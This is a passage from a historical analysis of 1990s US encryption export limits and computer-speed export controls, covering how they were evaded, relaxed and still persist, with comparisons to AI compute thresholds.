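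Some participants also claimed that the cost of breaking DES would fall tenfold every five years, which is almost exactly the same as halving every 18 months. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's wrote in 1998 that early predictions of falling costs had turned out to be "dead-on". The critics were right that DES would become cheap to break, but the most pessimistic of them expected it too soon. They estimated that a machine able to find a key a day would cost $20 million in 1976, which would have fallen to $200,000 by 1986 at the predicted rate. EFF spent about that much in 1998 and got a slower machine.

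The government planned for DES to last 15 years and promised to review it every five. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a later history by the agency responsible for the cipher, acknowledges that the critics were right about improving electronics. It adds that they warned DES would be very hard to change once it was widely used. The planned life ended in 1992, the year of the 40-bit agreement. The 1996 export limit was therefore based on the key length of a cipher already four years past its planned retirement.

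### Why the searches outran the trend

The average speed of the public searches rose about 234,000-fold between August 1995 and January 1999, from 850,000 to 199 billion keys a second. Doubling every 18 months would have raised it about fivefold. The comparison is rough because the first search attacked a different cipher, but most of the increase clearly came from using more machines and machines better suited to the task.

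The volunteer projects gave people with no budget large amounts of computing. Curtin and Dolske observe that analysts had sorted attackers by resources, from a lone individual to a well-equipped organisation, and that the internet blurred those categories. An estimate that assumed one person had one computer could be off by a factor of thousands within a few months, even if it predicted each computer's speed perfectly.

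Custom chips gave attackers a different advantage, because they started far ahead of ordinary computers. Wiener's *Efficient DES Key Search* (1994) had already given a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours on average. In 1997 he cautiously estimated that the same money would buy a machine that took 35 minutes. That is a sixfold improvement in about four and a half years, less than the eightfold improvement that the 18-month rule predicts. Anyone who judged DES by what ordinary computers could do missed the lead that custom chips already had.

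### What users lost

As computers got faster, the limits became obsolete in the sense that products below them stopped protecting their users. A 40-bit product worked the same way in 1999 as in 1992, but many more people could afford to break its encryption. The limit still served an intelligence agency that wanted to read foreign messages, since each one became cheaper to read. By contrast, better training methods make AI models below a fixed compute threshold more capable.

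Users could not easily make up for a short key. One common suggestion was to change keys often, for example every five minutes against a machine that took 35 minutes on average to find one. Wiener showed that this only doubles the expected time to break a key, to about 70 minutes, if the attacker moves on to each new key. The machine is equally likely to find a key at any moment within 70 minutes, so it has a 1 in 14 chance of finding each key in the five minutes before it changes.

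How soon buyers reacted is less certain. Peter Trei, who was involved in the demonstrations, recalled in *On 40-bit encryption* (2014) that foreign demand for American 40-bit products collapsed after the 1995 breaks because using them no longer counted as due diligence, but he gave no sales figures. DES remained in use after it became breakable. NIST reported that American financial firms still depended on it almost entirely 23 years after its adoption, although by then users could make it much stronger by applying it three times with different keys.

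A careful buyer who needed to keep data secret for many years had little reason to accept either limit. By the 1996 report's standard, a foreign clinic that wanted to protect medical records for 20 years needed a 90-bit key. Under the export rules issued that December, general-purpose American software without key recovery could normally be exported only with keys of 56 bits or fewer.

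## How did companies and programmers get round the limits?

By the mid-1990s, a determined person abroad could get stronger encryption than the export rules allowed. Programmers printed source code in books that could lawfully leave the United States, wrote new software abroad, and altered exported programs to use longer keys. Most people instead used whatever encryption came with their software, which the export limits often kept weak.

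### Source code in books

The American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, in the United States in June 1991. It soon spread around the world. Later versions used a cipher with 128-bit keys. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for a federal court, Zimmermann says the Customs Service investigated him for three years over the program's spread abroad. It closed the case in January 1996 without charges.

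While the investigation was still open, Zimmermann published the source code as a book. In *Author's preface to the book* (1995), he reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. In January 1995 the publisher, MIT Press, asked the State Department to confirm that the book was outside its control, and pointed out that a computer could scan the typeface. The department did not answer, and the book came out in March. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree. The government had already treated another book of encryption code as public information, but a floppy disk with essentially the same code as a munition. The disk's owner was challenging that distinction in court.

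In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995) described rebuilding the program at the University of Bremen from a scanned copy of the book. The foreword included a warning that the book might not be exportable, but Hortmann noticed that international distributors seemed to ignore it.

In 1997 Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc., published the code of version 5.0 in the same way. By then the export rules expressly exempted printed source code. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, activists took 12 volumes containing 6,000 pages of code to Norway. Ståle Schumacher, the Norwegian behind the scanning project, said that PGP Inc. had no part in it. But in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, Gene Hoffman (2020), then a manager at PGP Inc., recalls packing a box of the books and handing it to an acquaintance, who sent it abroad by courier. He says the Commerce Department opened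 an inquiry and dropped it after two weeks because selling a book was not illegal. His details may be unreliable, since he was writing 23 years later and wrongly places the transfer of encryption to the Commerce list after these events.

Antonomasia (1997), who took part, reported in *Text Formatting in Literary Works* that about 80 volunteers proofread the scanned pages. The scanning software was designed for ordinary language, so it misread "cfb" as "cib". It also mixed up tabs and spaces. For version 5.5, PGP Inc. printed visible marks for tabs and extra spaces and supplied an error-correction program. Two people then scanned the books and corrected 5,000 pages in roughly 100 hours, according to a message from one of them forwarded in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998).

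The Irish Times reported that a copy of version 5.0, presumably an illegal export, was on a Dutch server before the scanning of the books was finished, so foreign users did not have to wait for them. The books mattered to people who wanted a copy that nobody had exported illegally.

### Software from abroad

Programmers outside the United States could also write their own encryption software. In 1995 two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, released SSLeay, a free code library for SSL, which encrypted connections between browsers and websites. The *SSLeay and SSLapps FAQ* (1998) says that Young wrote it from scratch using only public documentation. The code had never been in the United States, so the American limits did not apply to it. *RSA Down Under* (McLellan, 1999) points out that RSA's patent on its public-key system was valid only in the United States, so it did not restrict SSLeay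 outside the country either.

Even an American company, C2Net, benefited from this work. The Californian firm, which employed Young and Hudson in 1998, sold a web server that customers could use worldwide with strong encryption. When the two men left to join RSA Data Security, other programmers took over the public code and released it as OpenSSL on 23 December 1998. According to OpenSSL (2018), two of these programmers first discussed the project at a conference in San Francisco. Yet McLellan notes that US law barred Americans from helping to develop OpenSSL.

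Netscape published most of its browser's source code in 1998 but had to leave out the encryption. According to McLellan, a team led by Young and Hudson put full-strength encryption back overnight. "The export policies assume that foreigners can't program," Zimmermann said in a report carried by LWN, a Linux news site.

These programmers still depended on their own country's laws. Australia controlled encryption exported on disks but had not extended this to downloads. When an Australian defence official suggested prosecuting Young and Hudson, the communications minister responded by calling the country's encryption policy an opportunity for local companies.

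American companies that wanted to sell foreign encryption had to show that they had not helped create it. In May 1997 Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, announced that it would sell software with 128-bit keys from Elvis+, a Russian company founded by former Soviet space scientists. CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban* (1997) called this an attempt to get around the export rules. Sun owned 10 percent of Elvis+, and technical help from Sun could have brought the software under those rules. The Commerce Department began a review, and the NSA asked for the source code, according to Mondaq's *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed*.

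Nine months later Sun was still waiting. *Sun Holding Off On Plans to Market Encryption System* (Clark, 1998) reported that lawyers had told Sun it needed no permission, but that Sun sold many computers to the US government and wanted to be a "good citizen". The executive in charge of the plan resigned to start a European company with the founder of Elvis+, and expected to employ much of its development team.

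RSA Data Security negotiated with the government before it began selling. In January 1999 it opened an Australian branch built around Young and Hudson. The Commerce Department required that no American technology or staff be involved in making the product. Young therefore rewrote any code whose foreign origin he could not document, including RC2 and RC4, RSA's own ciphers. RSA's engineers had to produce their original RC4 code to prove that Young's version was different. These details come from McLellan, a consultant to RSA's parent company who admired the result. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, was less impressed, and compared moving to Australia to escape US encryption controls with moving from Minneapolis to Chicago to escape cold winters.

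### Two editions of one browser

Netscape complied with the limits by offering two editions of its browser. The domestic edition used 128-bit keys, and a notice quoted in *Re: Fortify* (1998) reserved it for citizens and permanent residents of the United States and Canada. The export edition normally used 40-bit keys.

The export and domestic editions of Netscape's browser had much the same encryption code. McKay (1997) explains in *Fortify for Netscape* that the cipher functions had no built-in limit on key length. The export browser generated 40 secret bits and filled the rest of a 128-bit key with material that an eavesdropper could read. McKay, an Australian programmer, wrote a free program called Fortify that changed a few places in an installed copy of the browser so that all 128 bits were secret. Fortify first checked that it recognised the version, and it could reverse the change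 later. The modified browser's encryption was as strong as the domestic edition's whenever the website also supported 128-bit keys.

Version 4 of the export browser included 128-bit and 168-bit ciphers that worked without repair, but only with approved websites. Outside the United States, only certified banks could apply for approval, and McKay knew of none that had received it by October 1997. Netscape thus met the 40-bit limit, which applied to the keys the browser normally used, while sending abroad full-strength encryption code that users could enable after export.

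Some foreign companies sold products that strengthened the encryption in American browsers. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) describes one from Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, that sent a browser's web traffic through a separate program with 128-bit encryption.

### The key-sharing scheme in Lotus Notes

Under its January 1996 deal, Lotus gave the US government 24 of the 64 key bits in the export edition of Notes. In *Re: Lotus Notes*, a Lotus engineer posted the company's technical description of how this worked.

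For each new key, Notes generated 64 random bits. It encrypted 24 of them with a public key supplied by the US government and attached the result to the data. The government could recover those 24 bits with its private key and then search for the other 40. The receiving copy of Notes, which had the full key, encrypted the same 24 bits again and would not open the data if the result did not match the attachment. To shut the government out, users would have had to alter the software at both ends.

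Lotus also had to stop outsiders from exploiting the attachment. Because 24 bits have only about 17 million possible values, an outsider could have encrypted each one with the government's public key until one matched the attachment, and would then have faced the same 40-bit search as the government. The program therefore mixed random data into the 24 bits before encrypting them, and sent that random data to the recipient in encrypted form.

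The scheme preserved the government's access, which was one reason for the limit. But the 40-bit figure was no longer a very useful measure of strength, because a message's strength now depended on who was attacking it.

### Counting foreign products

A central argument against the limits was foreign availability, meaning that products equal to the controlled ones already existed abroad. In June 1999 Hoffman and colleagues, from George Washington University and the security company Network Associates, published a list of 805 hardware and software encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States. At least 167 used one or more of five ciphers that allowed keys longer than 56 bits. The most common of these ciphers was Triple DES, which applies DES three times and appeared in 123 products.

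The researchers started with a database that other surveys had built up since 1993. They posted a request for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and searched the web, where they found most of the new entries. In three weeks they added 149 products to the 656 listed in December 1997. They expected a longer search to find many more. Some of the growth since 1997 may therefore reflect better searching.

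Hoffman and colleagues provide good evidence that a buyer abroad could find strong encryption, but they had no figures for sales or market share. A free program with a few dozen users counted the same as a product used by a hundred banks. They identified 167 products as strong, about a fifth of the total. They judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average, but described no tests. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work.

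A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which both had a stake in the policy, found that American companies still dominated world software markets. It also found that customers could not easily judge a product's real strength and sometimes chose foreign products because of their labels. But a government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat, a German company founded four years earlier, had half the European market for internet banking software. Brokat had entered that market by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Encryption brought in at most 10 percent of Brokat's revenue, so the export limits could cost American companies much more than their encryption sales.

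### Delay for ordinary users

The limits may still have done much of what the government wanted. Lotus opposed them, but conceded in its 1996 description that export controls had been a success "by one very important measure", since no encryption system had come into mass use worldwide and most communication was still unencrypted. Diffie and Landau argue that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of cryptography, and that the policy worked for forty of them.

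Companies had reasons besides cost to avoid maintaining separate domestic and export editions. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. Encryption works best when designers build it in from the start. Selling a stronger edition at home also shows foreign customers that theirs is worse.

Even when a company offered stronger encryption at home, many Americans did not get it by default. In November 1996, Microsoft began selling 128-bit encryption for its browser and servers as a separate pack for customers in the United States and Canada. The pack cost $14.95, plus $5 for handling, and anyone who did not order it kept the weaker encryption. Few people were likely to order it, since, as Denning observed in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, users generally wanted encryption built into their software and would not pay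 more than the threat seemed to justify. In Lotus Notes, an American with the domestic edition could lose some protection when communicating with someone abroad, because the two copies used the longest key that both supported.

When the government dropped most key-length limits in January 2000, Netscape promptly offered its 128-bit browser worldwide in 23 languages, as InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser* reported. The company already had the technology, so the law was clearly why most foreign users had received a weaker version. It is harder to say how much sooner encryption would have become common without the controls, because cost, patents and weak demand would have slowed it anyway.

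In *H200*, a critique of several American export controls, Lewis counts the encryption limits as a failure. He argues that foreign software companies were displacing American ones until the government lifted the restrictions, and that the Americans then regained the lead. He gives no sales figures, and the 1996 government study supports the opposite conclusion for the earlier years. But the two views are compatible, because the limits could delay encryption for most users and still cause American companies to lose business.

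The delay had little effect on people with a strong reason to hide their messages. A careful criminal could install PGP, and a foreign bank could buy from Brokat. The limits mainly affected people who never thought about key length. This still helped intelligence agencies, because most messages remained easy to read and the encrypted ones were easier to notice.

### Why evasion was cheap

Copying software costs almost nothing, so once one strong program was abroad, any number of people could have it, and the government could not get it back. The two people who spent 100 hours on PGP 5.5 did the work for every later user. Diffie and Landau add that the controls assumed a finished product from an identifiable manufacturer, whom the government could hold responsible. But open-source software came from loose groups of programmers in many countries, and if a program left the United States without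 encryption, foreigners could add it.

Exceeding the limit was also technically easy. The export version of Netscape's browser already contained ciphers that could use 128-bit keys, so Fortify only had to change how the browser generated keys. Using the longer keys cost almost nothing, whereas an AI developer who goes above a compute threshold has to pay for the additional training.

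## Why were the limits given up, and what is left of them?

In January 2000 the United States largely stopped using key length to decide which encryption its companies could sell abroad. Software companies had fought the limits for years, and in 1999 Congress and the courts threatened to take the decision away from the administration. The 56-bit and 512-bit limits are still on the control list, but exceeding them usually requires little or no paperwork. Export-grade encryption also stayed in web software for years, and in 2015 and 2016 researchers showed that attackers could use it against people who had never chosen it.

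### The rules of 1998 to 2000

The December 1998 rule had removed the key recovery requirement for 56-bit exports, but the rules for longer keys still depended on the buyer's line of business. Under the rule (Federal Register, 1998), a hospital in an approved country could receive encryption of any strength, but a foreign drug manufacturer could not use the same exception. An online shop could use long keys to encrypt orders and payments, but not general messages or conversations between its customers. Exporters therefore had to know what business each customer was in and how the customer would use the software.

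On 16 September 1999 Vice President Gore announced that the administration would drop most of these distinctions and allow keys of any length. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) warned in *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review* that the administration had a long record of promising export relief and not delivering it. The administration had promised the new rules by 15 December, but postponed them after companies and privacy groups criticised a draft. According to the Congressional Research Service, the final version treated source code more generously and counted more products as retail.

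The new rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January. After one review, a company could sell a product with keys of any length to any private buyer outside seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. If the bureau raised no objection within 30 days of receiving a complete request, the company could start selling to those buyers. Sales to foreign governments depended on whether the bureau classed the product as retail.

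| Product | Private buyers | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, any key length | One review | One review |
| Other products, any key length | One review | Licence |
| Source code open to the public | Notice to the bureau | Notice to the bureau |

The definition of retail did not mention encryption strength. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (2000), an advance copy of the rule, defines a retail product as one the public can readily buy, for example in shops or in large volumes by mail order or online. Buyers must not be able to change its encryption easily or need much help from the seller, and the seller must not have customised the encryption for a particular buyer. Large network equipment, such as high-end routers, does not qualify.

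Once a product had passed a review, the company could lengthen its keys and keep exporting it without another review, as long as it certified in a letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed. Key length still mattered in a few cases. For example, mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits were no longer subject to the special encryption controls after their review.

Diffie and Landau call the new rules a clever compromise. They write that the main targets of American communications intelligence are national communication systems, and that the equipment protecting these systems did not count as retail. The new categories therefore separated governments from ordinary businesses, which key length had not done.

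These distinctions were also harder to apply than a numerical limit, because someone had to decide what counted as retail and who counted as a government. A company that offered non-retail software for download had to check that the computer requesting it did not have a foreign government address, such as one ending in ".gouv", and each user had to confirm that the software was not for a government. Telephone companies were another difficulty because they serve both governments and the public. They could use any product to serve the public, but needed a licence to use a non-retail product for a service specific to a government, such as a private network for one of its agencies.

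The European Union went further in June 2000, announcing an end to encryption export controls among its members and toward close partners, including the United States. The American government responded in July. Its October rule, also called *Revisions to Encryption Items*, removed the 30-day wait and the special treatment of government buyers for exports to the EU's 15 members and eight other countries. In June 2002 the export bureau, by then named the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), extended mass-market treatment to products with keys longer than 64 bits.

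### Lost sales and the end of key escrow

The best-documented explanation concerns key escrow. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute, including former officials, industry representatives and privacy campaigners. They concluded that escrow failed mainly because companies feared losing foreign customers, who would not want products the American government could unlock. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's working group on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, said everyone understood that the scheme would not work if companies did not want to build it.

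Events abroad seemed to support the companies. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission argued that escrow could drive people away from electronic commerce. After that, a worldwide escrow system had little chance.

Jarvis and Martin's interviews have weaknesses. They took place more than twenty years after the events, and only about one in five of the 55 people approached agreed to take part. Some of the participants had campaigned for the outcome they were explaining, and former officials could not discuss classified matters. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, said that nobody had looked closely at the claim that escrow would ruin foreign sales. He thought companies might have sold escrowed products abroad if each customer's own government had controlled access to the keys.

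The estimates of lost sales were rough. The Congressional Research Service cites a 1998 forecast by the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, that the existing policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. Besides lost encryption sales, that total included slower growth in other industries and savings that businesses would miss. More direct evidence came the same year from a government advisory committee, which reported that many business customers refused to buy software without strong security, and that American companies were forming partnerships with foreign encryption suppliers to meet the demand. This supports the claim that the controls hurt sales, but it doesn't support any particular figure.

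Historians disagree about how much industry mattered. A 2003 study by Pednekar-Magal and Shields, discussed by Jarvis and Martin, put more weight on Congress and argued that it would have ended the policy if the White House had not. Jarvis and Martin's interviewees gave Congress little credit. One of them, the former NSA technical director Richard George, thought court rulings were the main cause and did not think industry had much influence, though Jarvis and Martin question whether he was in a position to see the lobbying. Other writers credit Matt Blaze's 1994 discovery of a flaw in the Clipper chip, but the administration was still promoting escrow three years later.

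Jarvis and Martin date the end of escrow to late 1997. The export rules still required companies to file key recovery plans for 56-bit products until December 1998, and general limits on key length lasted another year. Their account explains why the government lost escrow, its preferred alternative to short keys, but not why it lifted the limits when it did. The two were connected, because the administration had offered longer keys in return for key recovery. Once that bargain failed, it had little to gain from withholding longer keys except delay.

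### Why 1999?

Companies had complained about the limits since 1992, so their complaints alone can't explain the timing. The public breaking of DES fits the dates better. EFF's machine found a DES key in July 1998, and two months later the administration announced that it would stop requiring key recovery for 56-bit exports. But the two-year permission for those exports was about to run out, so officials had to make a decision that autumn anyway. The break probably had more influence on what companies asked for next. According to the Congressional Research Service, they welcomed the new policy but argued that 56 bits were no longer enough.

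International support for the limits was also weakening. Diffie and Landau write that European governments lost interest in cooperating on the Wassenaar limits after reports about Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted satellite communications. These governments now wanted strong encryption to protect against American spying. France had long been one of the strictest countries on encryption, but Schneier reported that in January 1999 it decided to let people freely use keys of up to 128 bits. Without similar limits abroad, the American limits would mainly hold back American companies.

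In February 1999, Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced a new version of the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act, H.R. 850, which would have relaxed the export controls and prohibited the government from requiring key escrow. It gained 257 co-sponsors among the House's 435 members, a majority but less than the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Clinton. A veto, however, would have put the administration at odds with the technology industry just before an election. Diffie and Landau note that Gore, who was running for president, was thought to need Silicon Valley's support.

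Diffie and Landau argue that the White House gave way in September to keep control of the rules, because it could change a regulation more easily than a law. The bill was not quite as close to a vote as they describe. Five committees had approved five versions, and the Congressional Research Service found that they contradicted one another. Two of them, from the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees, would have strengthened the president's power to restrict exports. The House Rules Committee received all five in July and took no further action. Still, privacy groups saw the same difference between a regulation and a law, and they kept asking for legislation after the new rules came out because a later administration could reverse them.

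A Senate bill, S. 798, would instead have raised the general limit to 64 bits at once and, from January 2002, allowed exports of products that used the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). AES, which has keys of at least 128 bits, was the government's planned replacement for DES. The limit would therefore have risen on a fixed date to match the cipher that the government recommended for its own unclassified data. The bill passed the Commerce Committee in June 1999 but went no further.

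### Code as speech

Three people challenged the controls in court, arguing that computer code is a form of speech. Philip Karn owned the floppy disk that the State Department had classed as a munition. A judge in Washington dismissed his case in March 1996 because the arms export law did not let courts review what the president classed as a defence article. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to teach foreign students about encryption, lost in an Ohio court in July 1998.

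Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a mathematics student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the government restricted exports of ciphers but allowed exports of hash functions, which check whether data have changed. He wrote a short program that turned a hash function into a cipher, and sued when he could not get permission to export it. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. An appeals court agreed in May 1999. According to Schneier, the court objected that officials had unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

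People disagree about how much this case threatened the key-length limits. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, Sandy Harris called it the main reason for the change in policy. Arnold Reinhold replied that it concerned only the publication of source code, not the sale of finished products such as browsers. The court's reasoning was about source code, but Schneier reports that the court struck down the whole encryption export rule because it could not rewrite the text line by line. If the ruling had stood, it would have endangered the limits on finished products too.

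The government obtained a rehearing before a larger panel of judges, and the court withdrew its opinion. The January 2000 rule then let people publish source code online if they sent the bureau a copy or the web address. The government argued that this change had made the case pointless, and the court agreed, so the Supreme Court never considered the question. Diffie and Landau say the government had feared that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code.

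McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that policy papers for senior officials never treated the court cases as relevant to escrow. His account is good evidence about the period before 1998, when only lower courts had ruled. It is much weaker evidence about 1999, when an appeals court had struck down the rule and officials were preparing a new one that dealt with Bernstein's complaint.

### What intelligence agencies did instead

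The government also had its own reasons to want strong encryption in commercial products. Diffie and Landau point out that the armed forces were trying to save money by buying ordinary commercial software. If the export rules discouraged companies from building it in, the government would have to pay for special versions with strong encryption.

Some people, including Reinhold in 2014, suspect that the NSA accepted the change because it had found other ways to read messages. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, provide some support. Jarvis and Martin cite a 2010 British intelligence document, according to which the NSA had led an effort to break widely used internet encryption "for the past decade". Its methods included secretly weakening commercial products and influencing technical standards. The effort would have begun at about the time of the new export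 rules, so the agency may have turned to these methods because it had lost the public argument. The dates give less support to the idea that the NSA already had these methods and therefore no longer needed the limits.

The evidence is clearer for law enforcement. In September 1999, the month of the announcement, President Clinton proposed $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encryption. His proposal would also have let the government keep its decryption techniques secret in court. Officials were evidently planning for suspects to have strong encryption.

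The dates suggest that the limits ended in two stages. Resistance from companies and foreign governments defeated escrow by 1998. In 1999 the SAFE bill, the Bernstein ruling and weakening international support made the remaining limits risky to defend, so the administration wrote a looser rule while it still controlled the wording. This is an inference from timing, but the rule's contents support it. The administration kept the technical review and its power over sales to foreign governments, and relaxed the limits on mass-market products and published source code, where its opponents were strongest.

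### The numbers still on the control list

The key-length limits still exist, though people often describe them as having disappeared in 2000. *Key Length*, a Bureau of Industry and Security guidance page for exporters, shows that entry 5A002 of the Commerce Control List covers products that use symmetric keys longer than 56 bits, RSA keys longer than 512 bits, or elliptic-curve keys longer than 112 bits. Elliptic-curve systems are a type of public-key encryption that needs shorter keys than RSA. A 2001 copy of the *Commerce Control List* has the same three limits.

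Almost every modern product that encrypts data exceeds the 56-bit limit, since even the shortest AES key has 128 bits. The exporter's duties depend mainly on the kind of product and the buyer. Most exports go out under Licence Exception ENC or the lighter rules for mass-market goods. The table below simplifies the main duties and leaves out embargoed countries.

| Product above the limits | What the exporter must do |
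|---|---|
| Most mass-market products with standard ciphers | Classify the product; no report |
| Mass-market chips and similar components | Classify the product; report once a year |
| Most other ordinary products | Classify the product; report once a year |
| Products with non-standard ciphers | Ask the bureau to classify the product |
| Large network equipment, unpublished source code, products customised for governments | Ask the bureau to classify the product; report sales twice a year; obtain a licence for some government buyers |
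| Published source code with standard ciphers | Nothing further |

The lightest treatment dates only from March 2021. Until then, makers of ordinary mass-market products had to report yearly, and programmers had to notify the government when they published encryption code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) ended both duties for standard ciphers. The bureau expected 60 percent fewer yearly reports, because it calculated that three-quarters of the submissions covered only mass-market products and that 80 percent of the products in those submissions used standard ciphers. It expected notices about published code to fall by 80 percent.

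The remaining duties suggest what the government still wants to know. Exporters send their yearly reports to both the Commerce Department and an address at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters. Programmers who publish code with a non-standard cipher must still notify both. In 1992 the government gave quick approval only to two ciphers that one company kept secret. It now asks for more information about proprietary or unpublished ciphers than about well-known ones, however long their keys.

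The 56-bit limit has probably lasted because exceeding it puts little burden on most exporters. A company whose only duty is to classify its product correctly has no strong reason to campaign for a higher limit. Raising the limit would also take some effort, because it comes from the Wassenaar list, which members can change only by consensus.

### Export-grade encryption after 2000

Weak encryption stayed in existing software after the rules changed. A browser and a secure website agree on a cipher when they connect. In the 1990s, programmers added export-grade ciphers so that servers could communicate with export editions of browsers. Many servers still offered those ciphers 15 years later, when hardly any browser needed them.

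In March 2015 researchers at the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and other organisations disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could alter the browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade RSA, and the server would reply with a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected the key, but a bug made several widely used programs accept it. The attacker then had to find the two primes behind the key. In 1999 that had taken about 300 computers seven months, according to Schneier. By 2015 it took less than half a day and about $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same export key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could spend the $100 once and read many connections. Scans by the University of Michigan found that more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

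Two months later, David Adrian and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It used the export-grade version of Diffie–Hellman, another public-key method for agreeing on a secret key. The weakness was in the connection protocol, so even a browser without FREAK's bug could be attacked. About 8 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. The attacker needed a week of heavy computing to prepare for each 512-bit prime, after which breaking a connection took about a minute. Since 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, one week's work was enough to attack most of them.

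The DROWN attack, which Nimrod Aviram and colleagues published in 2016, was more surprising because it could break connections that used modern encryption and a 2,048-bit RSA key. It relied on SSL version 2, a 1995 protocol that included 40-bit export ciphers. The attacker recorded about a thousand modern connections, then sent some 40,000 specially altered messages to a server that still accepted the old protocol and used the same RSA key. Trying every possible 40-bit key on the replies revealed enough to decrypt one of the recorded connections. The computing took under eight hours and cost $440. A third of all secure web servers were vulnerable. About half of those did not accept the old protocol themselves but shared an RSA key with another server that did, often an email server.

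## Did regular updating save the similar limits on computer exports?

The government kept the 40-bit limit unchanged from 1992 to 1996 while computers became several times faster. Some AI laws provide for regular revision to address this problem, and the United States tried it in the same decade with another export control, a limit on the speed of computers that companies could sell to certain countries without a licence. Presidents revised this limit seven times between 1993 and 2002, taking it from 195 to 190,000 units of speed. The increases freed most ordinary computers from the rule, though sometimes months late, but they did not keep the limit tied to the military uses that officials wanted to prevent.

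### Rating a computer

Export officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure that CoCom adopted in 1990. The rating measured speed, whereas an AI compute threshold counts total operations. It depended mainly on how fast each processor carried out instructions and on the length of the numbers it handled. For a machine with several processors, the formula combined their ratings and subtracted an allowance for coordinating them. An Intel chip sold in 1999 rated about 1,300 MTOPS, and a computer with eight of them rated about 9,000, rather than eight times as much (10,400). These figures come from *Statement of Dan Hoydysh* (Hoydysh, 2000), testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of American computer companies.

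*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) explains that the formula's designers wanted it to depend only on hardware, so that officials could rate a computer without running any software on it. But two computers with the same rating could differ greatly in usefulness, because the rating ignored, for instance, how much memory a computer had and whether it was small and sturdy enough to work in an aircraft.

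### When can a limit work?

In a study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments, Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for whether any limit could work. They thought the controls made sense only if some dangerous work required a very fast computer, some hostile country was capable of that work, and the government could control sales of such computers.

The test sets a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that the government cannot realistically control, because manufacturers sell it in large numbers through many dealers or hostile countries can make equally fast computers themselves. The upper bound is the lowest speed above the lower bound that a dangerous use requires. A limit below the lower bound burdens companies without stopping anyone, and a limit above the upper bound allows exports of computers fast enough for the dangerous use.

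In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses, including the development of underwater sound sensors, started at about 7,000, and another, including military weather forecasting, at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have worked for a while. But Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

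Raising the limit could not solve this problem. The speed a task requires tends to fall as programmers improve the software, while ordinary computers get faster. Once ordinary computers are fast enough for a task, no limit can prevent it. The controls then remain useful only if other dangerous tasks, perhaps new ones, still need faster computers. The original reasons for the controls had already stopped applying. Goodman and colleagues found that anyone could buy enough computing power to design a working nuclear weapon, and that networks of ordinary workstations could do significant codebreaking.

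They recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year. Their upper bound was less certain than their lower one because they had only about three months for the study and based their estimates on the computers that American specialists used. They acknowledged that scientists with poorer equipment might manage with slower machines by writing better software.

### The limits from 1991 to 2006

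In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1 was mainly close allies, and tier 4 included countries such as Iran and Libya, to which the administration allowed almost no sales. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The new limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 was 7,000 MTOPS, at the top of the range that Goodman and colleagues had found workable. GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls* describes their study as a key element in the decision.

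The table gives the main limits for countries like those in tier 3. The figures for 1991 and 1994 are the speeds at which the government classed a computer as a supercomputer.

| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; 2,000 for military buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
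| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

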